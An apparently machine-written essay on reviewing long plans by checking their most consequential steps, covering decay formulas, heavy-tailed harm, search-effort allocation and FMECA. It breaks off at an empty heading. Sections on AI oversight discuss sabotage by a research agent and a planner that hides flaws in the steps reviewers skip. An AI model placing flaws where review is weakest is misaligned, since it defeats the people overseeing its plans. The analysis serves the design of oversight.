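# Reviewing Long Plans by Checking the Most Consequential Steps

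## Why checking a long plan step by step gets less reliable

Plan review means examining a proposed course of action before anyone carries it out. A planner, which may be a person, a team or an AI system, submits a plan of n steps, and a reviewer decides whether it may go ahead. A step is any unit the reviewer can check separately, such as an action, a component, a record or a change to a program. A step may contain a flaw, which is a defect that can cause harm if nobody catches it. Checking each step in turn for flaws, the obvious method, works well for ten steps but badly for a thousand, even if the reviewer is as careful on the last step as on the first. A common remedy is triage, which divides the reviewer's effort among steps according to how much each one matters to the outcome.

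The problem bears on AI because one proposal for using powerful systems safely relies on plan review. In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler argues against a single AI agent that both makes plans and acts on them. In his "open agency", generative models propose competing plans, other systems criticise and compare them, and separate systems carry out the chosen plan within fixed schedules and budgets. In his later *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, humans choose among the plans with AI advice. A reviewer can then read the plan before anything happens, which is impossible if the plan stays inside an agent. But Drexler recommends this arrangement for jobs with long plans, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He also wants monitors to watch the work and prompt revisions, which helps when a flaw's harm can still be undone.

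### The decay formula

Suppose each step is flawed with probability q, and a reviewer who checks a flawed step fails to notice the flaw with probability m, the miss rate. A flaw slips through a given step only if both things happen, which has probability qm. The step is therefore safe with probability 1 − qm, and the chance that nothing slips through in the whole plan is

(1 − qm)^n

If one step in a hundred is flawed (q = 0.01) and the reviewer misses three flaws in ten (m = 0.3), the chance falls as follows. The other columns show the same plans with no review and with a reviewer ten times better.

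| Steps | No review | Miss rate 0.3 | Miss rate 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 37% | 74% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 5% | 74% |

This fall in reliability is length-driven decay. The expected number of missed flaws, nqm, rises from 0.3 at 100 steps to 3 at 1,000. If a plan grows tenfold, the miss rate has to shrink tenfold to keep that number the same, and few reviewers can improve that much.

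The values in the example are, if anything, optimistic. Raymond Panko, who studies human error in spreadsheets, has collected measurements of both error rates and miss rates. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, puts the error rate for simple but nontrivial mental work at 1 to 5 per 100 actions. In 14 laboratory studies with 967 participants, people got 3.9% of spreadsheet cells wrong. In nine inspection experiments, reviewers found 60% of the errors on average, a miss rate of 0.4. With those two averages, the formula gives a 21% chance of a clean result at 100 steps and almost no chance at 1,000. This is consistent with intensive inspections of 85 working spreadsheets, which found errors in 94% of them, although owners who pay for an audit may already suspect trouble. The figures for software are less settled. Panko (2016) reports that lone inspectors find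 20% to 40% of errors, while Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, gives 40% to 60%, rising to 70% or 80% for groups. A miss rate of 0.3 is therefore closer to a team's than to one person's.

### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation assumes that flaws occur independently and with the same probability at every step, that the miss rate stays constant, and that every flaw counts equally.

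Evidence on the first comes from AI agents, though it concerns failures in doing the steps, not in reviewing them. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same arithmetic to tests by the research organisation METR. If a task consists of many subtasks and failing any one fails the whole, the chance of success falls exponentially with the task's length. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of 10,664 agent runs, found that this pattern fit best in 28 of 36 pairings of model and task. In the other eight, success dropped off at a threshold length, and strong models stayed near perfect until they reached it.

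In February 2026, Ord changed his mind about the constant rate. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepted a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate falls as a task goes on. In Hamilton's model, the exponent grows with the task's length raised to a power k, and k = 1 gives the simple formula. Estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI agents and are about 0.37 for humans. If flaws in a reviewed plan followed the agents' pattern, a 74% chance at 100 steps would fall to 30% at 1,000, compared with 5% under the simple formula.

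That may be too hopeful for any single plan. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that comparing different tasks cannot show whether the failure rate declines within each task or the tasks merely differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all plans come from careful planners, with qm = 0.001, and half from careless ones, with qm = 0.005. The average is still 0.003. Yet 19% of the thousand-step plans come through without a failure, nearly all of them from the careful planners, even though the risk per step stays constant within each plan. A reviewer with a single plan gains nothing from the mixture unless they can tell which kind of planner wrote it.

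Flaws can also cluster, since one misunderstanding may spoil twenty steps of a plan. For a given average number of flaws per plan, clustering makes a plan more likely to have no flaws, but flawed plans then have more flaws on average.

The constant miss rate is also doubtful because people miss more when there is less to find. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 29 publications on visual search, the kind of task that airport screeners and radiologists perform. In studies they cite, miss rates rose from 10% to 30% or 40% when experimenters only made the targets rarer. In the pooled data, searchers could still tell targets from non-targets about as well when targets were rare, but they required more evidence before reporting one. If plan review works the same way, reviewers will miss a larger share of errors as planners make fewer.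 If a planner cuts q to a tenth of its old value but the reviewer's miss rate triples, qm falls only to three tenths of its old value.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to reviewing plans. Reading a plan differs from visual search, and the smaller studies in the pool reported larger effects, which may reflect publication bias. The shift was also stronger when searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right, and plan reviewers seldom get that feedback.

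Miss rates also vary between flaws. Panko cites an experiment with 14 planted spreadsheet errors, three of which were each found by fewer than 10% of experienced developers. A second, similar reviewer will tend to miss the same errors. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a step the planner forgot is not on the list to be checked, and ranking the listed steps will not reveal it.

### Triage and unequal flaws

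Triage rejects the third assumption. In the formula, a misspelt name and a missing safety valve are the same event: one flaw, slipped through.

In a 2008 paper, Panko advises against inspecting only the hard parts of a spreadsheet, which he calls "cherry picking". Long formulas go wrong more often than short ones, but there are so many more short ones that most errors probably sit in the "easy parts". He seems right about where most errors are, and the number of errors matters in a spreadsheet because any wrong cell may corrupt the final figure. His argument is weaker where some flaws do far more harm than others, because a reviewer can then leave most of the errors in place and still catch the ones that matter.

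A host's plan for a dinner for thirty has 40 steps, and one guest has a severe peanut allergy. The *consequence* of a step is the harm that follows if a flaw in it goes uncaught; engineering standards call its rank "severity". A mistake with the napkins has almost no consequence, while peanut in the sauce could kill someone. *Criticality* is how much a step matters to the outcome, and usually combines its consequence with the probability of a flaw. If the roast has a one-in-five chance of burning and the sauce has a one-in-a-hundred chance of containing peanut, the sauce ranks higher, because poisoning a guest is more than twenty times as bad as ruining the roast. Some rankings skip the probability and use consequence alone. A step can also fail in several ways, which engineers call *failure modes*. The sauce may contain peanut or it may curdle, and only the peanut needs a second person to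 check for it.

The host picks four steps for close review (the *flagged* steps), all to do with the main course and the allergic guest's plate, and leaves the other 36 *unflagged*. Two of the unflagged steps are as dangerous as any of the flagged ones, because the dessert comes from a bakery that uses peanut flour and a helper will serve two dishes with one spoon. The *hidden critical share*, written δ, is the fraction of unflagged steps that are critical. At this dinner it is 2 in 36, or about 6%. The host cannot look δ up, because anyone able to list the critical steps among the 36 would have flagged them.

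If only 20 steps in a plan of 1,000 can do serious harm, the formula's exponent for serious flaws is 20, and the chance that no serious flaw slips through is 94% even when the reviewer gives every step the same attention. Triage lets a reviewer who knows which 20 they are spend less time on the other 980 and check the 20 more carefully. If that cuts the miss rate on the 20 steps from 0.3 to 0.03, the chance rises to 99.4%. The gain is largest when harm follows a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few very large values make up much of the total, and it shrinks with every critical step that the ranking overlooks.

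### Low stakes and high stakes

In some settings no single step can do serious harm, so triage helps little. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described such settings in his 2021 essay *low stakes alignment*. No handful of decisions makes much difference in them, and the outcome depends on the system's average behaviour over a long period. Christiano defines ρ as the most that any one decision can change the total value, and k as the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on what it did. Then ρk is the greatest damage that can happen before a correction, and the setting is low-stakes when ρk is small compared with everything at stake. The goal is to keep the total loss over T decisions, compared with a well-aligned system, to the order of ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision then shrinks towards zero as T grows.

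A reviewer in such a setting doesn't need to rank the steps. Checking a random sample and correcting the planner afterwards would keep average quality up, and the flaws missed in the meantime would do little harm.

In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions can do damage that later corrections can't repair. Christiano's earlier essay *learning with catastrophes* defines a catastrophe as an event too bad to allow even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian.

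In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) define Z as the fewest individually bad actions that could together cause an unacceptable outcome. Their example is an AI research agent in an offline data centre that resets after each job, where they argue that sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent could get away with. The decay formula describes the case in which Z is 1, so any single flaw is enough to cause disaster. In the thousand-step plan, where about three flaws go undetected on average, the chance of disaster is 95% if Z is 1 but practically zero if Z is 50. Triage suits a plan in which a handful of steps could each cause disaster alone and the rest could do so only in great numbers.

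Buhl and colleagues expect the low-stakes claim to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. To be cautious, they also assume that any remaining errors are the most harmful ones the system could make. A planner like that would put its flaws in the unflagged steps, so q would be highest where the reviewer looks least. But they also think it plausible, though they have no data, that people err less often where an error would be severe, so that the errors that get past human judges are mostly minor.

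A low-stakes setting can still be dangerous. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Things could still go badly wrong if nobody understood the pieces, and a reviewer who ranked them individually would find none that stood out as more consequential than the rest.

Triage therefore presupposes high stakes, and even then its success depends on whether the harm is concentrated in a few steps and whether a reviewer can recognise those steps beforehand.

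## When checking only the most consequential steps can offset length

The exponent in the decay formula is the number of steps in the plan. Triage replaces it with two smaller numbers, the number of critical steps the reviewer checks and the number the reviewer overlooks. Whether a long plan is safe then depends on how fast each number grows with the plan's length.

### Two classes of step

Suppose a reviewer flags F steps in a plan of n. All F are critical, and the reviewer checks them with a miss rate of c. Nobody checks the other n − F steps, and each of those has a probability δ of being critical. As in the decay formula, each step is flawed independently with probability q, but only flaws in critical steps count. A flagged step then lets a critical flaw through with probability qc. An unflagged step does so with probability qδ, because it has to be both critical and flawed. The chance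 that no critical flaw slips through is

(1 − qc)^F × (1 − qδ)^(n − F)

The table uses q = 0.01, F = 20 and c = 0.05. For comparison, the last column gives the chance for a reviewer who ignores the ranking and checks every step with a miss rate of 0.3, again counting only critical flaws.

| Steps | Hidden critical share δ | Only the 20 flagged steps checked | Every step checked |
|---|---|---|---|
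| 1,000 | 0 | 99% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 90% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 99% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 36% | 70% |

With a perfect ranking, length makes no difference, because the extra 9,000 steps can do no serious harm. But if 1% of the unflagged steps are also critical, the chance of a plan without serious flaws again falls with length. The shorter plan then has about 10 critical steps that nobody checks and the longer one has about 100, each with a 1% chance of a flaw. Checking the flagged steps more carefully can't make up for this. Even if the reviewer caught every flaw in those 20 steps, the longer plan would have only a 37% chance of being free of serious flaws.

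The point at which the two methods do equally well follows from the expected number of critical flaws missed. For triage it is q[cF + δ(n − F)], and for the reviewer who checks everything it is qm[F + δ(n − F)]. They are equal when

δ = F(m − c) / [(1 − m)(n − F)]

which is 0.73% for the thousand-step plan. Triage does better below that value and worse above it. Multiplying both sides by n − F gives the number of hidden critical steps at break-even, F(m − c)/(1 − m), or about seven. The length of the plan has dropped out. A ranking that overlooks seven critical steps is about as good as checking everything, whether the plan has a thousand steps or a million, so a longer plan needs a more accurate ranking. At 10,000 steps the break-even share is 0.07%.

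Showing that a ranking is that accurate takes a lot of work. A reviewer could judge whether randomly chosen unflagged steps are critical, which may take less time than looking for flaws. But if eight critical steps remain unflagged, a random sample of 31% of the unflagged steps still has a 5% chance of missing all eight. To be 95% confident that fewer than eight remain, the reviewer therefore has to sample about 300 steps in the shorter plan and about 3,100 in the longer one, and find none that are critical. This work grows in proportion to the plan's length, which triage was supposed to prevent.

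### The same comparison with equal effort

Checking everything also takes far more work, so the table above doesn't compare it fairly with triage. A fair comparison needs a rule for how the miss rate falls as the reviewer spends more time on a step. The standard rule comes from search theory, a branch of operations research that US Navy analysts began in the Second World War to find submarines. *Search Theory* (Morse, 1974) derives it for a person scanning an area by eye. If each glance has a small, independent chance g of finding the target, the chance of missing it in all k glances is (1 − g)^k, which is close to e^(−gk). The miss rate therefore falls exponentially with effort.

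Morse gives the example of searching for one book on shelves in random order. People scan 100 to 200 books a minute, including the time they lose to wrong titles that catch their eye. Someone who searches for as long as it would take to look at every book once has a 63% chance of finding the right one, because some books get two looks and others none. If that much searching is one unit of effort, one unit per step leaves a miss rate of 37%, two units leave 14% and three leave 5%.

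By this rule, triage in the thousand-step plan takes about 60 units, three for each of the 20 flagged steps. Checking every step at a miss rate of 0.3 takes about 1.2 units per step, or 1,204 in all, which is twenty times as much. The next table gives the chance that each method misses no critical flaw when both have the same budget and δ is 1%.

| How the reviewer divides the effort | 60 units | 1,204 units |
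|---|---|---|
| Equally among all 1,000 steps | 75% | 91% |
| Only on the 20 flagged steps | 90% | 91% |
| 3 units on each flagged step, the rest equally among the others | 90% | 96% |

With 60 units, triage is clearly better. An equal division would leave a miss rate of 94% on every step, and triage would remain better as long as fewer than 31% of the unflagged steps were critical. With 1,204 units, using them all on the flagged steps is wasteful, because almost nothing is left to find in those steps after the first few units. The best of these divisions is to check the flagged steps closely and still look at the rest.

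None of these divisions stops the decay. If the plan grows to 10,000 steps and the budget stays at 1,204 units, the last method gives 41%. Getting back to 96% would take about 35,000 units, which is 29 times the original budget for a plan ten times as long. The budget has to grow faster than the plan because there are ten times as many hidden critical steps and the miss rate on each has to be ten times lower.

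### Heavy tails

In the two-class model, every critical step is equally bad. Real consequences vary more, and people who favour triage often appeal to the "80/20 rule", by which 20% of the steps carry 80% of the harm. The usual mathematical model for this is the Pareto distribution, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used it to describe wealth. If x_min is the smallest consequence, the fraction of steps with a consequence above x is

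p = (x_min/x)^α

The exponent α controls the tail, and a smaller α means a heavier one. When α is above 1, the steps above x account for a share (x_min/x)^(α − 1) of the total. Eliminating x from the two expressions gives the share held by the top fraction p of the steps:

p^(1 − 1/α)

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives this result and estimates exponents for a dozen quantities. It reports the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1, so subtracting 1 gives α estimates of 0.80 for the intensity of wars (battle deaths relative to population), 1.09 for the largest American fortunes and 1.30 for the populations of US cities. According to *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013), the 80/20 rule holds exactly when α is ln 5/ln 4, or about 1.16.

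At that value the top 2% of steps account for 58% of the total consequence, so 20 checks in a thousand-step plan cover more than half of it. At α = 2 the top 2% account for only 14%. The next table shows what happens as plans get longer for a reviewer who ranks the steps perfectly and can always check 20 of them.

| Steps | Fraction checked | Share covered, α = 1.16 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
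| 100 | 20% | 80% | 58% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 58% | 27% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 42% | 13% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.02% | 31% | 6% | 1.4% |

A heavier tail slows the fall in the share of consequence covered but doesn't prevent it. To keep covering 58% at α = 1.16, the reviewer has to check 2% of the steps, which means 200 checks for a 10,000-step plan and 2,000 for a 100,000-step plan. If the reviewer makes only 20 checks, the total consequence of the unchecked steps grows quickly with length. The average consequence of a step at this exponent is α/(α − 1), or 7.25, times the smallest consequence, x_min. The unchecked steps therefore have a total consequence of about 3,000 times x_min in a 1,000-step plan and about 42,000 times x_min in a 10,000-step plan.

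The figures for α = 1.16 probably overstate the benefit of triage. The formula assumes infinitely many steps, including rare, enormously consequential ones that most thousand-step plans don't contain. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (2014) shows that the top share in a finite sample tends to be lower than the formula's value, and that for very heavy tails the gap remains even in very large samples. A typical thousand-step plan therefore has less than 58% of its total consequence in its top 20 steps.

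The same bias makes it harder to estimate concentration from past plans. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) adds that the measured top share tends to be higher in two samples combined than in the average of the two. An organisation that pools the records of fifty plans will therefore tend to see more concentration than a reviewer will find in the next plan. Average severity from past plans is also unreliable. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) explains that the variance of a Pareto distribution is finite only when α exceeds 2, so at the 80/20 exponent a single extreme case can change the average even in a long record.

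### Tails so heavy that a few steps dominate

When α is below 1, the mean is infinite and the formula for shares no longer applies. The largest consequence in a plan and the total both grow roughly as n^(1/α), so the worst single step accounts for a non-negligible share of the harm however long the plan gets. *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (2018) traces this result to earlier work by Bingham and Teugels. The worst step's share is larger when α is smaller.

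*Extreme value theory, Poisson-Dirichlet distributions and FPP on random networks* (2009) gives a way to measure how much the largest steps dominate the total harm. For a very long plan, the expected sum of the squares of each step's share of the total is 1 − α. At α = 0.5 this is 0.5, the same value as for a plan in which two equally bad steps cause all the harm.

At α = 0.5, the top 20 steps of a long plan typically hold about 97% of the total consequence, but the amount outside them grows with the plan's length. In units of the smallest consequence, the expected total outside the top 20 is about 52,000 in a plan of 1,000 steps and about 5.3 million in one of 10,000. A reviewer who checks the top 20 therefore covers the same share of both plans but leaves a hundred times more harm uncovered in the longer one. A steady 97% is a good result for an insurer that collects premiums in proportion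 to the total at risk, but a bad one for somebody who needs the uncovered harm to stay below a fixed limit, such as the loss of a spacecraft or a patient's death.

The power-law model may also not hold for the largest harms, because a plan can't destroy more than everything at stake. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* notes that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range and that some, possibly including the sizes of forest fires, fall off sharply at the top. Once a plan is long enough to contain many steps near the ceiling on harm, no single step can account for most of the total, and the covered share falls as it does in the table.

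### The condition for escaping decay

In both models, the expected number of steps whose consequence exceeds a fixed limit grows in proportion to the plan's length. Under a Pareto distribution, a plan of n steps has an expected n(x_min/x)^α steps above a limit x, which is proportional to n for every value of α. If 20 steps in a thousand are above the limit, then about 200 in ten thousand will be. A heavy tail makes the worst steps much worse than the typical one, but the expected share of steps above the limit stays the same as the plan grows.

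The table below assumes a perfect ranking. The reviewer flags every critical step, can check them all, and misses 5% of the flaws in them. The columns differ only in how the number of critical steps grows.

| Steps | Always 20 critical steps | Number grows as √n | Number proportional to n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 73% | 0.005% |

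Triage can offset length only if the number of critical steps grows more slowly than the plan. With a fixed miss rate, slower growth only delays the decline in the chance that no critical flaw slips through. To prevent that decline, the number of critical steps has to stop growing. The number of hidden critical steps has to stop growing too, and each of these lowers the chance more than a flagged step does because nobody checks it. With 20 flagged steps, a reviewer who wants at least a 90% chance that no critical flaw slips through can tolerate at most nine hidden critical steps, whatever the plan's length. If the ranking overlooks a constant share of the steps, however small, a long enough plan will exceed that limit.

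A reviewer could also keep lowering the miss rate. For 200 critical steps to be as safe as 20 were, the miss rate on each must fall from 5% to 0.5%, which takes 5.3 units of effort per step instead of 3. Total effort rises from 60 units to about 1,060. That may be worth the effort if the exponential rule still holds at such low miss rates, which is doubtful when people do the reviewing.

Whether critical steps multiply depends on why the plan is getting longer. At the dinner for thirty, one guest had a peanut allergy. If the host invites 300 people from the same circle, about ten will have the allergy, so the number of dangerous steps grows with the plan. If the host keeps the thirty guests and adds place cards and a seating chart, the plan gets longer but the number of dangerous steps stays the same. Triage suits plans that grow by adding routine work around a fixed set of irreversible actions.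 A planner can sometimes also remove a critical step instead of checking it, for instance by buying the dessert from a bakery that uses no peanuts.

People have to measure how concentrated the consequences are in a given field, as nuclear engineers have done for the components of power plants.

### Dividing the effort

Except in the last row of the budget table, the reviewer has so far either checked a step or skipped it. A ranking also lets the reviewer vary how much effort each step gets, and search theory has a solution for the best way to divide that effort. In *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, Koopman (1953) considered how to divide limited effort between two related tasks. He had worked on the problem during the Second World War, when he studied how to split an aircraft's flying time between two areas of sea if a submarine was more likely to be in one than the other. Koopman (1957)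 later published the general theory, which had first appeared in a confidential Navy report.

To apply it to a plan, let w be a step's criticality, here flaw probability times harm. After e units of effort, the expected harm remaining in the step is we^(−e). A little more effort reduces this at the rate we^(−e), so every unit buys less than the one before. Now suppose the reviewer has divided the effort so that this rate is higher for one checked step than for another. Moving some effort from the second to the first would prevent more harm at no extra cost. In the best division, therefore, all checked steps have the same rate, λ, and solving we^(−e) = λ gives

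e = ln(w/λ) if w is greater than λ, and e = 0 otherwise

Effort rises with the logarithm of criticality, and steps with criticality below the cut-off λ get none, because even the first moment spent on them would prevent less harm than the same moment spent elsewhere. The budget determines λ, and a larger budget lowers it, so more steps get checked. Richardson (1986) proves the result in *Search Theory* by subtracting λ times effort from the harm prevented at each step. If each step gets the effort that maximises this difference, no other division of the same total effort can prevent more harm.

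*A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) derives the cut-off for Koopman's two areas. The searcher gives the less promising area no time until another hour in the better one is no more promising than an hour in the other. For two steps of a plan, one a hundred times as critical as the other, this means the reviewer gives the first ln 100 ≈ 4.6 units of effort entirely to the more critical step, then divides each further unit equally between the two.

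Charnes and Cooper (1958), in *The Theory of Search*, recast the problem as convex programming, with a method that could run on a computer. They concentrated on separate sites instead of a continuous stretch of sea. Morse's version for separate sites is the closest to plan review. He allows several targets at once and mentions searching for failures in complex equipment, which may have more than one.

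In his example, four sites have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of containing a target, and the searcher has one unit of effort. The exact solution is to put 0.64 units on the first site and 0.36 on the second, which finds 0.28 targets on average. Putting all the effort on the first site finds 0.25, and dividing it equally among the four finds 0.22. The third site gets effort only when the budget exceeds 1.1 units, and the fourth only when it exceeds 3.2.

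Engler summarises a result by James Dobbie that the best division of a large amount of search effort is the best division of a first part plus the best division of the remainder, given that the first part found nothing. A reviewer who doesn't know how much time there will be can therefore start at the top of the ranking and widen the search as time allows, and the early choices will still have been the best ones if the review ends early.

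Without a fixed budget, the cut-off is where further effort stops being worthwhile. For mineral prospecting, where the value of each site also matters, Morse concludes that a site probably isn't worth surveying if the first dollar spent on it is expected to return less than a dollar. A reviewer can stop at the step where another hour of checking is likely to prevent too little harm to justify the time.

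### How much the best division gains

In a thousand-step plan with α = 1.16, equal flaw probabilities and 60 units of effort, the best division of effort checks the top 70 steps and prevents 60% of the expected harm. Spending three units on each of the top 20 steps prevents 55%, and dividing the effort equally among all the steps prevents 6%. At α = 2, these three approaches prevent 17%, 13% and 6%. All these figures use the formula for shares, so they too are somewhat high for a real plan. Most of the gain comes from having a ranking, and fine adjustments to the effort add little. Even the best division prevents a smaller share of the harm in a longer plan. With the same 60 units and ten times as many steps, it prevents 43% at α = 1.16.

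For the two-class model, the rule reduces to comparing c with δ. A flagged step checked down to a miss rate of c still has a probability qc of containing an undetected critical flaw. An unchecked, unflagged step has a probability qδ. So the reviewer should check the flagged steps until c falls to δ, and only then start on the rest. If δ is 1%, this takes 4.6 units per flagged step, or 92 in all. A reviewer with 60 units is therefore right to ignore the unflagged steps, even though about ten of them are critical. A reviewer with 1,204 units should spend 5.7 on each flagged step and 1.1 on each of the others, which raises the chance that no critical flaw goes undetected from 96% to 97%.

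The logarithm also makes the rule tolerant of small errors in the ranking. If the reviewer underestimates a step's criticality by half, a step that deserves three units gets 2.3, and 10% of its expected harm remains instead of 5%. If the reviewer underestimates it a hundredfold, the step falls below the cut-off and all of the harm remains. Rankings therefore don't need to be precise, but they do need to avoid gross errors, especially judging a harmful step to be harmless.

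All of this assumes that the chance of missing a flaw falls exponentially with checking time. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered the exponential assumption fairly realistic for many military searches but not for some others, and solved the problem for a more general relation between effort and detection. There are reasons to expect departures in both directions. Morse points out that an orderly search, which never covers the same ground twice, does better than a random one. If one careful pass over a step were certain to find any flaw in it, the best approach would be to give each step either one full pass or none, working down from the top of the ranking until time runs out.

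Reviewers are more likely to depart from the exponential rule in the other direction, because some flaws are much harder to see than others, like the planted spreadsheet errors that almost nobody found. Richardson notes a similar effect in search, where detection no longer follows an exponential when it is uncertain how well the detector works. Suppose reviewers find half of all flaws at 1.8 times the average rate and the other half at a fifth of it. Three units of effort then leave 28% of the flaws undetected, instead of the 5% the exponential rule predicts, and getting down to 5% takes 11.5 units. A reviewer who trusts the rule will think the flagged steps are much safer than they are.

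The rule also assumes that planners don't position flaws to avoid review. A planner who knows the cut-off can place flaws just below it, as some public buyers keep contract values just below a threshold. For a target that tries to evade the searcher, Morse recommends varying the search at random so that the target can't count on any area being unwatched.

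## FMECA and the Space Shuttle's Critical Items List

To divide effort by Koopman's rule, a reviewer needs to estimate how critical each step is. Engineers have a standard procedure for making such estimates for the parts of a machine, called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA). According to the Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1993), a guide for engineers, NASA developed the method, and most analysts came to follow the version in an American military standard, MIL-STD-1629A. NASA also had a notorious failure with it in January 1986, when a part that had been in the top class of NASA's ranking for three years destroyed the Space Shuttle *Challenger*.

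### From failure modes to severity

The military standard is the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). Analysts who follow it first define the system by recording what each part does, in which phases of a mission it runs, for how long and in what conditions, and what would count as its failure. They draw block diagrams to show which parts depend on which. Then they take the parts one at a time and list the ways each could fail, considering whether it might start too early, fail to start on time, work only intermittently, fail to stop, lose its output or deliver too little.

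Next they trace the effects of each failure mode from the part to its assembly and then to the whole system. If a fuel pump stops, the local effect is that no fuel flows, the next effect is that an engine stops, and the end effect may be the loss of the aircraft. The worst potential consequence determines the severity category.

| Category | Name | Worst potential consequence |
|---|---|---|
| I | Catastrophic | Death, or loss of the aircraft, ship or other weapon system |
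| II | Critical | Severe injury, or major damage that ends the mission |
| III | Marginal | Minor injury, or minor damage that delays or degrades the mission |
| IV | Minor | Unscheduled maintenance or repair |

The analysts also record how an operator would notice each failure and what backup would compensate for it. They then look for design changes that would remove the failure, starting with failures in categories I and II. If no change is practical, they must justify the design under four headings: the features that make the failure unlikely, the tests that would reveal it, the inspections that would catch it, and how this design or similar ones have performed.

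FMECA has several limitations. Analysts normally treat each failure as the only one, and consider combinations mainly when the first failure would go unnoticed or when the part is a backup. The standard doesn't apply to software. Because analysts start from a part that fails, they can also miss accidents in which every part works as intended. The Department of Defense acknowledges that the greatest criticism of FMECA was that it had done little to improve designs, because analysts often worked apart from the designers and finished too late.

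### The criticality number

The second half of the procedure adds probability. For each failure mode, the analysts calculate a criticality number:

C = β × α × λ × t

- λ is the rate at which the part fails in any way. Analysts usually take a base rate from a handbook and multiply it by factors for stress, environment and quality.
- α is the share of those failures that take this particular form. The α values for all of a part's failure modes add up to one.
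- t is the time the part operates in that phase of the mission, in hours or cycles.
- β is the probability that the loss named in the severity category follows once the failure has happened.

For rare failures, αλt is close to the probability that the failure mode occurs during the mission, so it corresponds to q in the decay formula.

In the standard's worked example, a part has a base failure rate of 0.10 per million hours. The factors are 1.5 for how the part is used, 40 for its environment and 1.2 for its quality, which raise λ to 7.2 per million hours. The part runs for one hour and β is 0.5. Two of its failure modes are in category II, with α values of 0.3 and 0.2. Counted per million hours, their criticality numbers are

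0.5 × 0.3 × 7.2 × 1 = 1.08

0.5 × 0.2 × 7.2 × 1 = 0.72

and their sum, 1.80, is the part's criticality number for category II. Since each mission lasts an hour, this means 1.8 expected losses of that kind in a million missions.

The same part has a category IV failure mode with an α of 0.5. If β is 0.5 for this mode too, its criticality number is also 1.80, even though its worst possible effect is an extra repair. The number doesn't measure harm, so it ranks failure modes only within a severity category. To compare categories, analysts plot the failure modes on a criticality matrix, with severity on one axis and probability on the other, and give priority to those closest to the corner where both are highest. The standard doesn't specify how many category II losses are as bad as one in category I.

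β is often the weakest of the four factors, because it is a matter of the analyst's judgment. The standard suggests 1.00 for an actual loss, 0.10 to 1.00 for a probable loss, up to 0.10 for a possible loss and 0 for no effect. Two analysts who agree that a loss is "probable" can therefore differ almost tenfold. Koopman's rule tolerates small errors, but a tenfold underestimate would leave half of the expected harm in a step that deserved three units of checking. The Department of Defense warns that criticality numbers rest on subjective judgments and should serve only to set relative priorities.

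### Multiplying scores

Many manufacturers and hospitals replace the failure rates with scores. A team rates each failure mode from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, then works down from the highest. Because the procedure needs no failure data, it is attractive where none is available.

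John Bowles (2003), in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes, Effects and Criticality Analysis*, objects that such scores are ordinal, meaning they rank failures but don't measure the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but it may be twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. Suppose failure A scores 3 for severity and 4 for occurrence, failure B scores 5 and 2, and both are equally hard to detect. Leaving detection out, the products are 12 and 10, so A comes first. If the scale had labeled B's severity 7 instead of 5, B would have scored 14 and come first, even though the order of severities would be the same.

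Multiplying the scores can produce large errors. Suppose each point on both scales stands for a tenfold increase. A failure with a severity of 9 and an occurrence of 1 then has a hundred times the expected harm of one that scores 4 on both. But the products are 9 and 16, so the lesser failure ranks higher. The team should add the scores on scales like these, because they are logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities.

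Risk priority numbers also produce many ties. Multiplying three scores from 1 to 10 can give only 120 different products, and 24 combinations of scores give 60. If two failures both have a detection score of 6, one with a severity of 10 and an occurrence of 1 ties with one with a severity of 1 and an occurrence of 10, so a rare fatal failure ranks the same as a frequent minor one. A ten-point severity scale also treats the worst failure as at most ten times as bad as the mildest, which hides most of the difference in severity that makes triage worthwhile.

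Matrices that sort probability and severity into bands have a related weakness, which Louis Anthony Cox analysed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). For example, a matrix might have two bands on each axis, divided at 50 on a scale of 100. A failure with a probability of 45% and a harm of 90 has an expected harm of 40.5. Another with a probability of 55% and a harm of 55 has an expected harm of about 30, but the matrix rates it higher because it is in the upper band on both axes. Cox shows that when severe failures tend to be the rare ones, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. This case is important because designers of dangerous machines try to make severe failures rare.

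### Two teams, one process

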